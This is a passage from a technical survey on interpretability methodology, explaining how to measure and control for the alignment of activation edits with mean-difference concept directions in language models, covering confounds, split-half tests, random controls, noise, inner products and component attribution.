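Many contrast sets use multiple-choice questions, so their two sides may also differ in the answer letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset in which the acceptability of a behaviour depends on context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They had four models answer A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected, and recorded activations just before the answer. The mean difference in activations between expected and taboo scenarios ought to represent social acceptability, but it also reflects whether the model is about to answer C or A.

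To separate the effect of the letters from the effect of their meanings, Gao and colleagues froze each direction and changed what the letters meant. In one version, A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A direction for acceptability should now favour A over B, while a direction for letters should still favour C over A. Averaged over their three contrasts, steering raised the log-probability of the original target letter relative to the original source letter by 3.0, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The corresponding shift toward the right meaning was −0.3, a slight move away from it. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. It weakened but persisted when the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, so the directions partly encode an answer's position in the series.

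When the researchers took activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. Halfway through the models, meaning had a larger effect than letters, and letters had the larger effect only in later layers. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with meaning having the larger effect in the fullest version of the test. Meaning also had the larger effect across the models overall on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgments about everyday actions, perhaps partly because most of the directions for that dataset came from middle layers.

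Gao and colleagues found a few dimensions to which the model's choice of letter is especially sensitive. These dimensions contained 15% of each direction's squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect. The rest of the direction produced 1%. An edit along that remainder would have a cosine of about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with the whole direction but would hardly change which letter the model chose.

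If researchers assign the letters so that each one stands for the concept equally often, the letters' contribution should cancel in the average.

### Length, syntax, word overlap and format

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list five things that often differ between contrast sets along with the concept: length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing. They build vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", and try to hold everything else constant, so both prompts ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. Both lists include "money" and "finance", but only the list for "bank" includes "teller" and "account", and only the list for "treasury" includes "bonds" and "reserve".

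A language model generates 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and filters cut these to about 130 by discarding pairs in which a clue gives away the answer, the lists differ in length by more than two tokens, or the clues largely repeat those of another pair. On a scale from 0 to 2, the resulting vectors scored 1.28 when used to steer sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the related word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. Another filter requires a classifier to be able to distinguish the positive activations from the negative ones. This removes prompts that fail to produce a contrast, but it cannot detect confounds such as length or format, which would also make the two sets easy to separate.

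Shared syntax can also mislead researchers when they test a direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a vector that came from a risk-taking questionnaire but shifted answers on a personality questionnaire more than on the original one. The paper attributes this to sentence form. The prompts used to build the vector began "Act as if you're someone who", and the personality items begin "I see myself as someone who", whereas the risk items are bare descriptions of activities. The prompts shared more vocabulary with the risk items, so a check for word overlap alone would have wrongly predicted a larger shift on the risk questionnaire.

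### Split halves and fresh prompts

A basic test of a direction is to split the prompts in half, compute a vector from each half and take the cosine between the two vectors. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran this test on about two million short stories, which they had two language models write for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. Each side of a pair has 1,000 stories, in five languages and ten genres, and every story has a partner with the same setup and characters. The table gives typical results for the three models they studied.

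| What differs between the two estimates | Cosine between directions | AUROC on held-out stories |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, 8 per side | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Stories, 128 per side | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |
| Stories, 500 per side | 0.994–0.995 | not given |
| Language | 0.95–0.96 | 0.997–0.999 |
| Genre | 0.91–0.92 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Model that wrote the stories | about 0.87 | 0.993–0.998 |
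| Prompt format around the story | 0.90–0.98 | not given |

With eight stories per side, a vector already classifies new stories well, but a second vector from eight other stories points somewhere quite different. High detection accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction is precise enough to judge edits. A simple model fits the first two rows. If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise, and the noise's squared length falls in proportion to the number of stories N, the expected cosine between two estimates is

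1 / (1 + k/N)

A cosine of 0.43 at N = 8 gives k ≈ 10.6. With that k, the formula predicts 0.92 at N = 128, which matches the measured value. At N = 500 it predicts 0.98, slightly below the measured value, probably because those halves kept each story with its partner and so had less noise. The same noise lowers an edit's measured alignment with the direction.

Some concepts need more stories than others. Pairs whose two sides use similar vocabulary converge slowly. Truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were both among the slowest 5% in every model. Eight stories per side are enough to give a fair idea of which concepts will converge slowly.

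Related concepts can have very similar directions. The vector for warmth versus coldness, for example, had a cosine of 0.94 with the one for empathy versus indifference. To test whether such vectors are two noisy estimates of the same direction, Scherbakov and colleagues compared each concept with its nearest neighbour using different halves of the data, so that shared noise could not inflate the similarity. They also corrected each concept's agreement with itself for the full number of stories. In all three models, every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. So warmth and empathy are distinct directions, but almost any edit that moves the state toward one will also appear to move it toward the other.

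The researchers also tested whether the vectors depended on particular words. Word counts alone separated the two sides of a typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with generic nouns such as "thing" and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, but the vector for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78.

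The directions in this study agree far better than Noël's, most likely because the two contrast sets vary differently. Each of Noël's framings is one fixed passage repeated around every task, so its peculiarities never average out, whereas the stories in this study express a concept in a thousand different ways. Format changes applied equally to both sides of the contrast and mostly cancelled. Still, each concept began with one short description of the contrast, and a different description or a different opposite could shift the result. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a vector for calm largely measures pleasant versus unpleasant when computed against the average of many other emotions, but is more specific when computed against anxiety. They therefore treat a direction as representing a pair of concepts rather than a single one.

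Independently designed prompts are a harder test than random halves of one prompt set. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from questions with four kinds of planted cue. The vectors are meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for three of the cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and the fourth aligned with none of them. When the cue stayed the same and the question dataset changed, most cosines were between 0.72 and 0.91. The exception was a vector from layer 3, so the layer may have mattered there as much as the questions.

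### Whether the model treats the direction as special

All of these tests compare one set of prompts with another. Another approach is to push the activation in various directions and measure how strongly the rest of the model responds. Models largely dampen small pushes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, from July 2026, describes experiments that rotate an activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how far the activation near the end of the model moves. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating toward mean-difference directions for wealth and gender produced a clear response at smaller angles than rotating toward random directions.

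Random vectors are a lenient comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A stricter control computes a mean difference from texts paired at random, so that it differs from a concept direction only in having no concept. The researchers then pushed along mixtures of two directions and fitted the boundary at which the model begins to respond:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the pushes along the two directions, each measured in units of the push needed along that direction alone. If p is 2, a mixture takes the same overall push as a single direction. If p is larger, a mixture needs a larger push, which suggests that the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions. The average p was 2.42 for mean-difference directions, a result that held in six models, and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired texts. The effect is modest, since at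 p = 2.42 an even mixture needs an overall push about 6% larger than either direction alone.

This is evidence that mean-difference directions lie close to ones the model uses. It does not show that a direction is labeled correctly, since a direction for prompt length might also pass. The researchers regard the property as necessary but not sufficient, because when they searched for directions with a high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

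### Concepts with several directions

Two good contrast sets might also disagree because the concept has no single direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several perpendicular vectors, b₁ to bₖ, that each control whether a model answers factual questions truthfully. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0 and not all 0

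The vectors were trained to meet three conditions. Adding one should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, projecting it out should make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither edit should much change its responses to unrelated instructions. In Qwen2.5 7B, projecting out directions sampled at random from the cone flipped every answer, even when the cone had five dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of answers flipped fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five. The mean difference had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first axis of the cone and close to 0 with the others.

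These results may be weaker evidence about truth than they seem, because a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would satisfy the first two conditions. Gao and colleagues' results on answer letters make that a serious possibility. A single direction flipped at least 98.6% of answers in all five models, so the experiment shows that additional directions can work but doesn't show that they are needed.

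There is a stronger case for using more than one dimension when a concept has many values. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering such concepts, represents them as flat regions of several dimensions that need not pass through the origin. It also tests whether steering can reach a concept's full range. A single direction could pass an ordinary steering test even if it covered only part of that range.

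If a concept occupies a cone, an alignment near 0 with one direction is inconclusive, because the edit may lie along a perpendicular axis of the cone. A negative alignment is more informative, because two vectors inside the same cone have no negative coefficients and so cannot have a negative cosine. This reasoning applies only if the direction used for measurement lies inside the cone, and the mean difference in Yu and colleagues' experiment lay mostly outside it.

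A direction can be useful without being the only possible one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun compared vectors from seven types of prompt on 36 datasets of model behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the seven types steered about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. To see how this can happen, suppose a later part of the model measures the concept by taking a dot product with r = (1, 1), and two contrast sets give v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the dot product by 1.

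The two directions in the same example can still mislead when used to judge edits. The edit Δ = (1, −1) leaves the model's own reading of the concept unchanged, but its alignment is 0.71 with v₁ and −0.71 with v₂, so either direction alone would suggest a substantial effect.

### Reporting alignment with several directions

The cosine between two directions limits how much an edit's alignment with one can differ from its alignment with the other. If an edit has an alignment of −0.30 with one direction, and a second direction has a cosine of 0.96 with the first, the edit's alignment with the second must lie between −0.56 and −0.02. If the cosine is 0.37, as between Noël's framings, that alignment could be anything from about −1.00 to 0.78. In general, when the cosine between two directions is positive, the edit's alignments with them are certain to have the same sign only if the square of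 the cosine plus the square of one of the alignments is more than 1. For an alignment of −0.10, the cosine would therefore have to be above 0.995.

Those are worst cases. If the rest of the edit is unrelated to the second direction, an alignment of −0.30 with the first corresponds to about −0.11 with the second. But edits are seldom random, and a researcher usually can't rule out that the rest of an edit is related to the second direction.

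It is safer to build several directions from independently written prompts that vary in wording, format and the model that writes them, and to report the edit's alignment with each direction and the cosines between directions. A direction built from shuffled labels provides a baseline with little extra work. Noël recommends the same practice for detection scores, showing the result for every framing instead of a summary, and estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. That number is only a rough guide for edits. Averaging over the directions can hide disagreement. For example, alignments of −0.30 and +0.20 average to −0.05, which looks like no effect even though the sign depends on the prompts.

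## How the alignment of an edit with a direction is measured

This table gives four numbers for how an edit Δ relates to a concept direction v. Here v is the unnormalized difference between the average activations of the two contrast sets, so ‖v‖ is the distance between those averages.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine (alignment) | Δ · v / (‖Δ‖ ‖v‖) | Is the edit mainly about this concept? |
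| Signed projection | Δ · v / ‖v‖ | How far did the edit move the state along the direction? |
| Relative projection | Δ · v / ‖v‖² | How large is that move compared with the gap between the two prompt sets? |
| Squared cosine | (Δ · v)² / (‖Δ‖² ‖v‖²) | What share of the edit's squared length lies on the direction? |

In the earlier example, with v = (3, 4) and Δ = (−1, −3), the cosine similarity is −0.95, the scalar projection is −3, the relative projection is −0.6, and the share of the edit's squared length that lies along v is 0.90. The relative projection of −0.6 means that the edit moved the state toward the negative set by 60% of the distance between the two averages.

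In high-dimensional spaces, an edit's cosine with the direction and its projection onto the direction can disagree widely. Suppose the gap between the prompt sets is 5. An edit of length 1 with a cosine of −0.8 has 64% of its squared length on the direction but moves the state along it by only 16% of the gap. An edit of length 40 with a cosine of −0.1 has 1% of its squared length on the direction but moves the state along it by 80% of the gap. Someone who reported only cosines would probably dismiss the longer edit, and someone who reported only projections might mistake it for a targeted change to the concept.

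A part that makes up only a small share of a vector's squared length can also matter for what the vector does. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines the part of a steering vector that lies in high-curvature directions, along which the effect of a push changes fastest. That part made up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the vector without it had a cosine above 0.974 with the original. Removing it still made the vector better at controlling the model, whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it.

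The signed projection depends on the scale of the activations, which tends to grow in later layers. Doubling every activation doubles the signed projection but leaves the other three measures unchanged, so it is poorly suited to comparing layers or models, and the relative projection is better. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun measures single activations on a similar scale, κ, which is −1 at the average of the negative set and +1 at the average of the positive set. An edit changes κ by twice its relative projection. Braun cautions that κ is meaningful only if the direction approximates the behaviour well and the model represents the behaviour's strength linearly.

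### One cosine for many prompts

Most edits differ from prompt to prompt. To summarize their alignment with a direction, a researcher can either compute a cosine for each prompt and average the cosines, or average the edits and compute one cosine.

Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, an edit moves the state by 1 along v and by 10 in a different random direction perpendicular to v. The cosine with v is about 0.10 on every prompt, so the average cosine is also about 0.10. If the edits are averaged first, the perpendicular parts mostly cancel, leaving a perpendicular length of about 1, and the cosine rises to about 0.71. The average cosine measures how well a typical single edit aligns with v, while the cosine of the average edit measures how well the part shared across prompts does. For the signed projection, the order doesn't matter, because its average over prompts equals the projection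 of the average edit.

The average cosine and the cosine of the average edit can have opposite signs. If nine edits move the state by −1 along v and one moves it by +20, the average cosine is −0.8 and the cosine of the average edit is +1. A few long edits can dominate the average edit, but the average cosine counts every prompt equally because it scales each edit to length 1 before averaging. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* also scales differences to length 1 before combining them into a concept direction. If the scaled differences scatter evenly around one true direction, their sum gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction.

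Braun measured the cosine between each pair's difference in the contrast sets and the mean difference. Behaviours with a higher average cosine were easier to steer reliably. Unlike the mean difference, this average depends on how the prompts are paired.

### The chance level

To judge a cosine of −0.1, a researcher needs to know how often an unrelated edit would produce one. Start with an edit that is equally likely to point in any direction. Scale it to length 1, call it u, and rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis. The rotation changes no angles, and the cosine is now just the first entry, u₁. Because u has length 1,

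u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

where d is the number of dimensions. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The entry u₁ is positive as often as it is negative, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

Activations in Llama 2 7B Chat have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between a random edit and the direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of −0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and a random edit would be that far from zero less than once in a billion draws. An edit with this cosine has only 1% of its squared length along the direction, but that is 41 times the average for a random edit, which is 1/4096, or about 0.024%. In three dimensions, random cosines spread evenly from −1 to 1, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates.

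The formula works well for truly random directions. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) drew 320 such directions for Qwen3-14B and measured their cosines with a mean difference for resisting sycophancy. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.0141, the value the formula gives for about 5,000 dimensions.

### Random controls with the right covariance

Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and edits usually do too, so chance cosines are often larger than 1/√d. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) shows this for word vectors. Their cosines matched the predicted distribution after whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. According to the paper, the cosines should spread more widely without whitening, and it suggests using the inverse of their variance as an effective number of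 dimensions.

If unrelated edits average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of their cosine with v is approximately

√(vᵀΣv / tr Σ)

with v scaled to length 1. The numerator is the variance of the edits along v, and tr Σ is their total variance over all directions. Suppose that 16 of 4,096 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, for a total of 5,680. If v is one of the 16 high-variance directions, the standard deviation is 0.13, and a cosine of −0.1 is unremarkable. If v is one of the others, the standard deviation is 0.013, and the same cosine is 7.5 standard deviations from zero.

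When v is itself a random draw with the same covariance, the standard deviation is about 1/√PR, where

PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses as a measure of effective dimension. In the example it is about 197, so chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.07, more than four times what 1/√4096 would suggest.

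Where real concept directions lie seems to depend on the case. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) compared concept directions in 17 models with the covariance of each model's output vectors (one per vocabulary token). The concept directions leaned toward low-variance parts of the space, averaging −0.28 on an index where 0 means no lean. But random directions also scored negative, and the average difference between concept and random directions was only −0.08, so most of the measured lean was not specific to concepts. Concept directions leaned further than random ones in 13 of the 17 models.

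Luo and colleagues' data suggest the opposite for a different covariance. They drew random directions from the subspace spanned by the eight directions in which Qwen3-14B's activations varied most. The cosines between these random directions and the mean difference had a standard deviation of about 0.34. The maximum possible is 1/√8, or about 0.35, so roughly 90% of the mean difference's squared length must lie in that subspace. An edit that stayed in the subspace for reasons unrelated to sycophancy could easily have a cosine of ±0.3 with the mean difference.

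A suitable control takes little work:

1. Collect activation differences between randomly paired ordinary texts, at the same layer and token position and in the same chat format as the edit. Unrelated edits of the same kind are better still, if any are available.
2. Use these differences as controls, or compute their covariance Σ and draw as many new vectors as needed by multiplying standard normal vectors by the matrix square root of Σ.
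3. Compute the cosine of every control with v.
4. Count the controls, k out of B, whose cosines are at least as far from zero as the edit's. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 20 control directions, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 directions in each of its comparisons, and Luo and colleagues used 320. Both had to run a model with every direction. Computing cosines doesn't require this, so there is little reason to stop at a few hundred controls.

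Researchers often scale random control vectors to the length of the edit. Gao and colleagues, for example, scaled five random vectors to the length of each steering vector and kept them fixed across prompts and answer formats. Matching lengths matters for projections and effects on behaviour, but it does not change a cosine, which does not depend on length.

### Noise in the direction

A direction estimated from prompts differs from the true one, and the difference usually makes alignments look weaker. Let t be the true direction and v the estimate, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.7 between them. Then

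v = 0.7t + 0.71n

where n is an error of length 1, perpendicular to t. For an edit whose true alignment is 0.5, the measured alignment is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, plus 0.71 times the edit's cosine with n. If the error is unrelated to the edit, this last term averages zero. With 4,096 equally variable dimensions it would typically shift the reading by only about 0.01, so repeating the measurement with the same v and similar edits would keep giving values near 0.35.

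The true direction t is unknown, but researchers can estimate how close the estimate v is to it. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of r with t, they have a cosine of about r² with each other. In Scherbakov and colleagues' study of generated stories, directions estimated from two separate groups of eight stories per side had cosines of around 0.43 with each other. Each therefore had a cosine of about 0.66 with the direction that unlimited stories would give, so an edit with a true alignment of 0.5 would be measured at 0.33. With 128 stories per side, it would be measured at 0.48.

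If directions estimated from two halves of the data have a cosine of s with each other, the direction estimated from all the data has a cosine of about √(2s/(1 + s)) with the true direction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports values of s of at least 0.91 for most of its vectors and 0.45 to 0.84 for some image vectors. Measured alignments are on average 2% too small when s is 0.91 and 21% too small when it is 0.45. Dividing the measured alignment by the estimated cosine with the true direction corrects for this, and noise in the edit can be corrected in the same way. The correction covers only random error. It misses a fault shared by both halves, such as positive prompts that are all too long, because s stays high.

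### False agreement from shared activations

Noise weakens alignments when it is independent, but noise that enters both the edit and the direction can create an alignment out of nothing.

Take three averages, a, b and c, from separate batches of prompts that do not differ in any real way. Each equals the same vector plus its own noise, with total variance σ². A researcher computes a direction v = b − c and an edit Δ = a − c. The noise in c appears in both, so their dot product averages σ², while each has an average squared length of 2σ². The cosine is about

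σ² / 2σ² = 0.5

even though there is no concept and no edit. If the researcher measures the edit from b instead, so that Δ = a − b, the cosine is about −0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions these values barely vary between repetitions, so a test against random directions would call them overwhelming evidence.

This can happen when someone uses the same stored average of the unedited model's activations both to build v and as the "before" state, but takes the "after" state from other prompts. A real difference between the contrast sets reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Running the model on the same prompts before and after the edit cancels most of the noise in Δ. Using separate prompts for v and Δ is safer because they then share no noise.

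Noël's shuffled control, which randomly reverses the subtraction within each pair, has a related weakness. Luo and colleagues built 320 such directions from one set of 128 prompt pairs. Their cosines with the original direction had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of them exceeded 0.5. Writing dᵢ for the difference within pair i and m for the mean difference scaled to length 1, they predict this standard deviation as

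root mean square of (dᵢ · m) / root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖

which gives 0.61 here. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not help. Simulated values for 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer ran from 0.44 to 0.92, although all of these came from two related model series.

If an edit has an alignment of −0.5 with the original direction, and a shuffled direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the original, the edit would tend to have an alignment of about −0.3 with the shuffled direction. A researcher who saw this might wrongly conclude that the original alignment was an artifact. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosine between each shuffled control direction and the original. It also helps to reverse exactly half of the pairs, as they did in other tests, because any part of the difference that is identical in every pair then cancels.

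### Centring

Activations from unrelated texts can have high cosines just because they share a large common part. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, an image-and-text model. If each activation is a common vector plus an independent part, the common vector must be about 1.7 times as long as the independent part.

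Centring means subtracting an average activation to remove what activations have in common. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) wanted a vector for a single concept, such as Jupiter, without writing a set of negative examples. They took the activation on the word and subtracted the average over 100 baseline words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". Without this step, the shared component would have dominated their cosine similarities.

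Mean differences and edits don't need centring, because the subtraction already cancels the common part. Subtracting the average edit from every edit would remove any shift they all share, so it would be a mistake when testing whether the edits moved the state toward a concept. Centring matters for whole vectors, such as the output of a model component, which can include a large part that is the same on every prompt. Deleting the component also deletes that part, so a researcher should say whether the alignment was measured on the whole output or only on the part that varies.

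### Which inner product

Cosines and projections depend on the choice of inner product, a rule for combining two vectors into a number. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no reason to prefer it, at least at the last layer. At that layer, a token's score is the dot product of the model's final state with the token's output vector. Multiplying the second entry of every state by 10 and dividing the second entry of every output vector by 10 leaves all the scores unchanged. But the edit (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), and its cosine with the direction (1, 0) falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

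Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, are perpendicular. They assume that knowing whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French reveals nothing about whether it is male or female. For two changes to the final state, this leads to

⟨Δ, v⟩ = Δᵀ Cov(γ) v

where γ is the output vector of a token picked at random from the vocabulary. Since Δ · γ is the change that Δ causes in a token's score, the corresponding cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes caused by Δ and those caused by v. Stretching and shrinking entries as above doesn't affect it.

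The choice of inner product can change the sign of the cosine. For example, let the direction be v = (2, 1) and the edit be Δ = (−2, 1). The ordinary cosine is −0.6. If the two entries of the output vectors vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9, the causal cosine is (−4 + 9)/13, or about 0.38.

Critics doubt that the causal version captures anything specific to meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular concepts Park and colleagues report occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Whitening alone can produce them in high-dimensional spaces. Acharya and colleagues tested a related idea by using the causal geometry to map concepts between languages. It beat a plain method in 50.3% of comparisons, while a covariance with the same variances but random directions did so in 51.0%. This is good evidence against the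 causal directions for that task, but weaker evidence about their use in measuring edits.

The correct inner product for the last layer might not be fixed. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry depends on the current state, because an edit that affects only very improbable tokens hardly changes the model's predictions. For small edits, they replace Cov(γ) with a covariance that weights each token by its current probability. How this carries over to middle layers is still an open question.

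*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* raises a different problem. Probes and displacements are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of numbers. A displacement, such as an edit or a mean difference, stretches with the space, but a probe's weights must shrink where the space stretches, or its readings would change. In the stretching example, the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), so its reading of the edit stays at 2.

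So the dot product of an edit with a probe needs no inner product to be chosen, while the cosine of an edit with a mean difference does. A cosine between an edit and a probe's weights mixes the two kinds of object and can mislead badly. The vectors for adding and reading a concept already differed in the "cat" and "happy" example, and Garg and colleagues prove that they can be almost perpendicular unless both have lengths close to 1. For example, if a model stores a concept by adding (1, 100) and reads it with (1, 0), adding the concept raises the reading by a full unit but has a cosine of only 0.01 with the probe. With probe weights w, a better measure is

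(Δ · w) / (v · w)

which is the change in the probe's reading as a share of the gap between its average readings on the two contrast sets. It does not depend on how anyone stretches or rotates the space.

For routine work, the ordinary cosine in the residual stream remains a sensible default if the edit and the direction come from the same layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues against carrying directions unchanged from one layer to another. It also argues against taking cosines among the queries and keys inside an attention head, because the model can be rewritten to change those angles without changing its behaviour. If the sign of the cosine changes under a second reasonable inner product, it is too fragile to interpret.

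### Separating correlated concepts

An edit's squared cosines with overlapping directions can't be added together as shares of the edit. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues' directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.94 with each other, so an edit exactly along warmth would have a squared cosine of 1 with warmth and 0.88 with empathy, for a total of 1.88.

Regression can separate the two concepts. Write the edit, scaled to length 1, as a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ plus a remainder perpendicular to both directions, where v₁ and v₂ also have length 1. If r is the cosine between the directions and b₁ and b₂ are the edit's alignments with them, then

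a₁ = (b₁ − r b₂) / (1 − r²)  a₂ = (b₂ − r b₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose an edit has alignments of −0.50 with warmth and −0.47 with empathy, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is r = 0.94. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are then −0.50 and 0, so the overlap between the directions explains all of the edit's alignment with empathy. The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, here 0.25, is the share of the edit's squared length that lies in the plane of the two directions.

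When directions are this close, a small measurement error can change the split considerably. If the alignment with empathy were −0.50 instead of −0.47, both coefficients would be −0.26, so an error of 0.03 is enough to change the result from "only warmth" to "equal parts warmth and empathy". In such a case, the data show that the edit moved the state away from what the two concepts share, but not which concept is responsible. Contrast sets that vary warmth while holding empathy fixed would provide better evidence than further calculations with the same alignments.

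Any vector can be divided along any directions, so a split along named directions also needs a control. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) divides a vector along two meaningful directions plus a remainder, then repeats the division with random directions. In one version of the control, the random directions are perpendicular to both original directions. The names are informative only if adjusting the named parts works better than adjusting the random ones.

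When there are many concepts, a table of cosines between all pairs of directions shows which pairs will cause the problem. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) makes such a table with the causal inner product and treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

### Reading the result

| Alignment | What it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, outside the range of the controls | The edit moved the state toward the positive set | Overlap with related concepts; activations used for both Δ and v |
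| Within the range of the controls | No detectable movement specific to this direction | Relative projection, in case the edit is long; noise in v |
| Negative, outside the range of the controls | The edit moved the state toward the negative set | Order of subtraction; what the negative prompts contained |

A positive value does not guarantee that the model will express the concept more. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. The paper reports several such directions, across different models and concepts.

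A measured alignment near zero is informative only if the measurement could have detected a real alignment. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction, an edit with a true alignment of −0.2 would have a measured alignment of −0.06, which could easily fall within the range of the controls.

The meaning of a negative value depends on where the activation started. On Braun's κ scale, a relative projection of −0.6 moves an activation from the positive average, at +1, to −0.2, slightly past the midpoint. An activation that starts at the negative average, at −1, moves to −2.2, which may be further out than the activation of any prompt in the contrast sets. The direction was never tested there, so interpreting the value requires extrapolation. A negative value is also ambiguous when the negative set is made of opposites. On a direction for praise versus insults, for example,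 moving from praise toward neutral text and moving from neutral text toward insults both give negative values.

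## What negative alignment says about removing a component

Deleting a component whose output is c changes the activation at that point by −c, the removal edit. Because c and −c have opposite alignments with a concept direction v, an alignment of −0.4 means the component pushed the activation away from the concept if the researcher measured c, but toward it if the researcher measured −c.

| Alignment of the output c | Alignment of the removal edit −c | Role of the component | Projection after deletion |
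|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | It was supplying the concept | Lower |
| Negative | Positive | It was writing against the concept | Higher |
| Zero | Zero | Neither | Unchanged |

Researchers say a component "writes" the vector it adds to the residual stream. The table follows from subtraction, so it always holds for the given prompt at the point of deletion. The deletion also changes the input to later layers, and only an experiment can show how this affects their outputs.

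### An example with three components

Let v = (1, 0, 0), and suppose the outputs of three components add up to the activation (2.5, 2, 4). The activation's projection on v is 2.5.

| Output c | Projection of c | Alignment of c | Alignment of −c | Projection left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |

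Deleting the first output lowers the projection from 2.5 to −0.5, and deleting the second raises it to 3.5. Deleting the third changes the projection least because that output is short, even though its alignment is perfect. Projection is therefore the better basis for choosing which component to delete, and alignment helps in judging how much unrelated material would be removed with it.

Projections also add when we remove several components at once. Deleting the first two outputs changes the projection by −3 + 1 = −2, which leaves 0.5. Alignments can't be combined this way. The two outputs have alignments of 0.60 and −0.45, but together they have an alignment of 0.41, which is neither the sum nor the average.

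### Crediting components by projection

The same additivity lets researchers divide a concept's projection among the parts of a model. If v has length 1, then

h · v = e · v + c₁ · v + c₂ · v + … + cₙ · v

*SWEET* (2026) describes this kind of score for attention heads and single MLP neurons. The score is negative when a component contributes against the direction. It generalises direct logit attribution, in which v is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit, or score, of one particular next token. The projection is then the amount that a component adds directly to that logit.

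A vector written at layer 5 stays in the residual stream, so its dot product with a direction computed at layer 20 is meaningful. But the dot product leaves out the component's influence on everything the model computes between those layers.

The sign of the alignment can also depend on whether a researcher uses a component's average output or the difference in its output between the two contrast sets. Suppose a head's output has a projection of −1 on positive prompts and −3 on negative ones. The head writes against the concept on every prompt, yet it contributes +2 to the gap between the sets. Deleting the head raises every projection and makes the two sets harder to tell apart.

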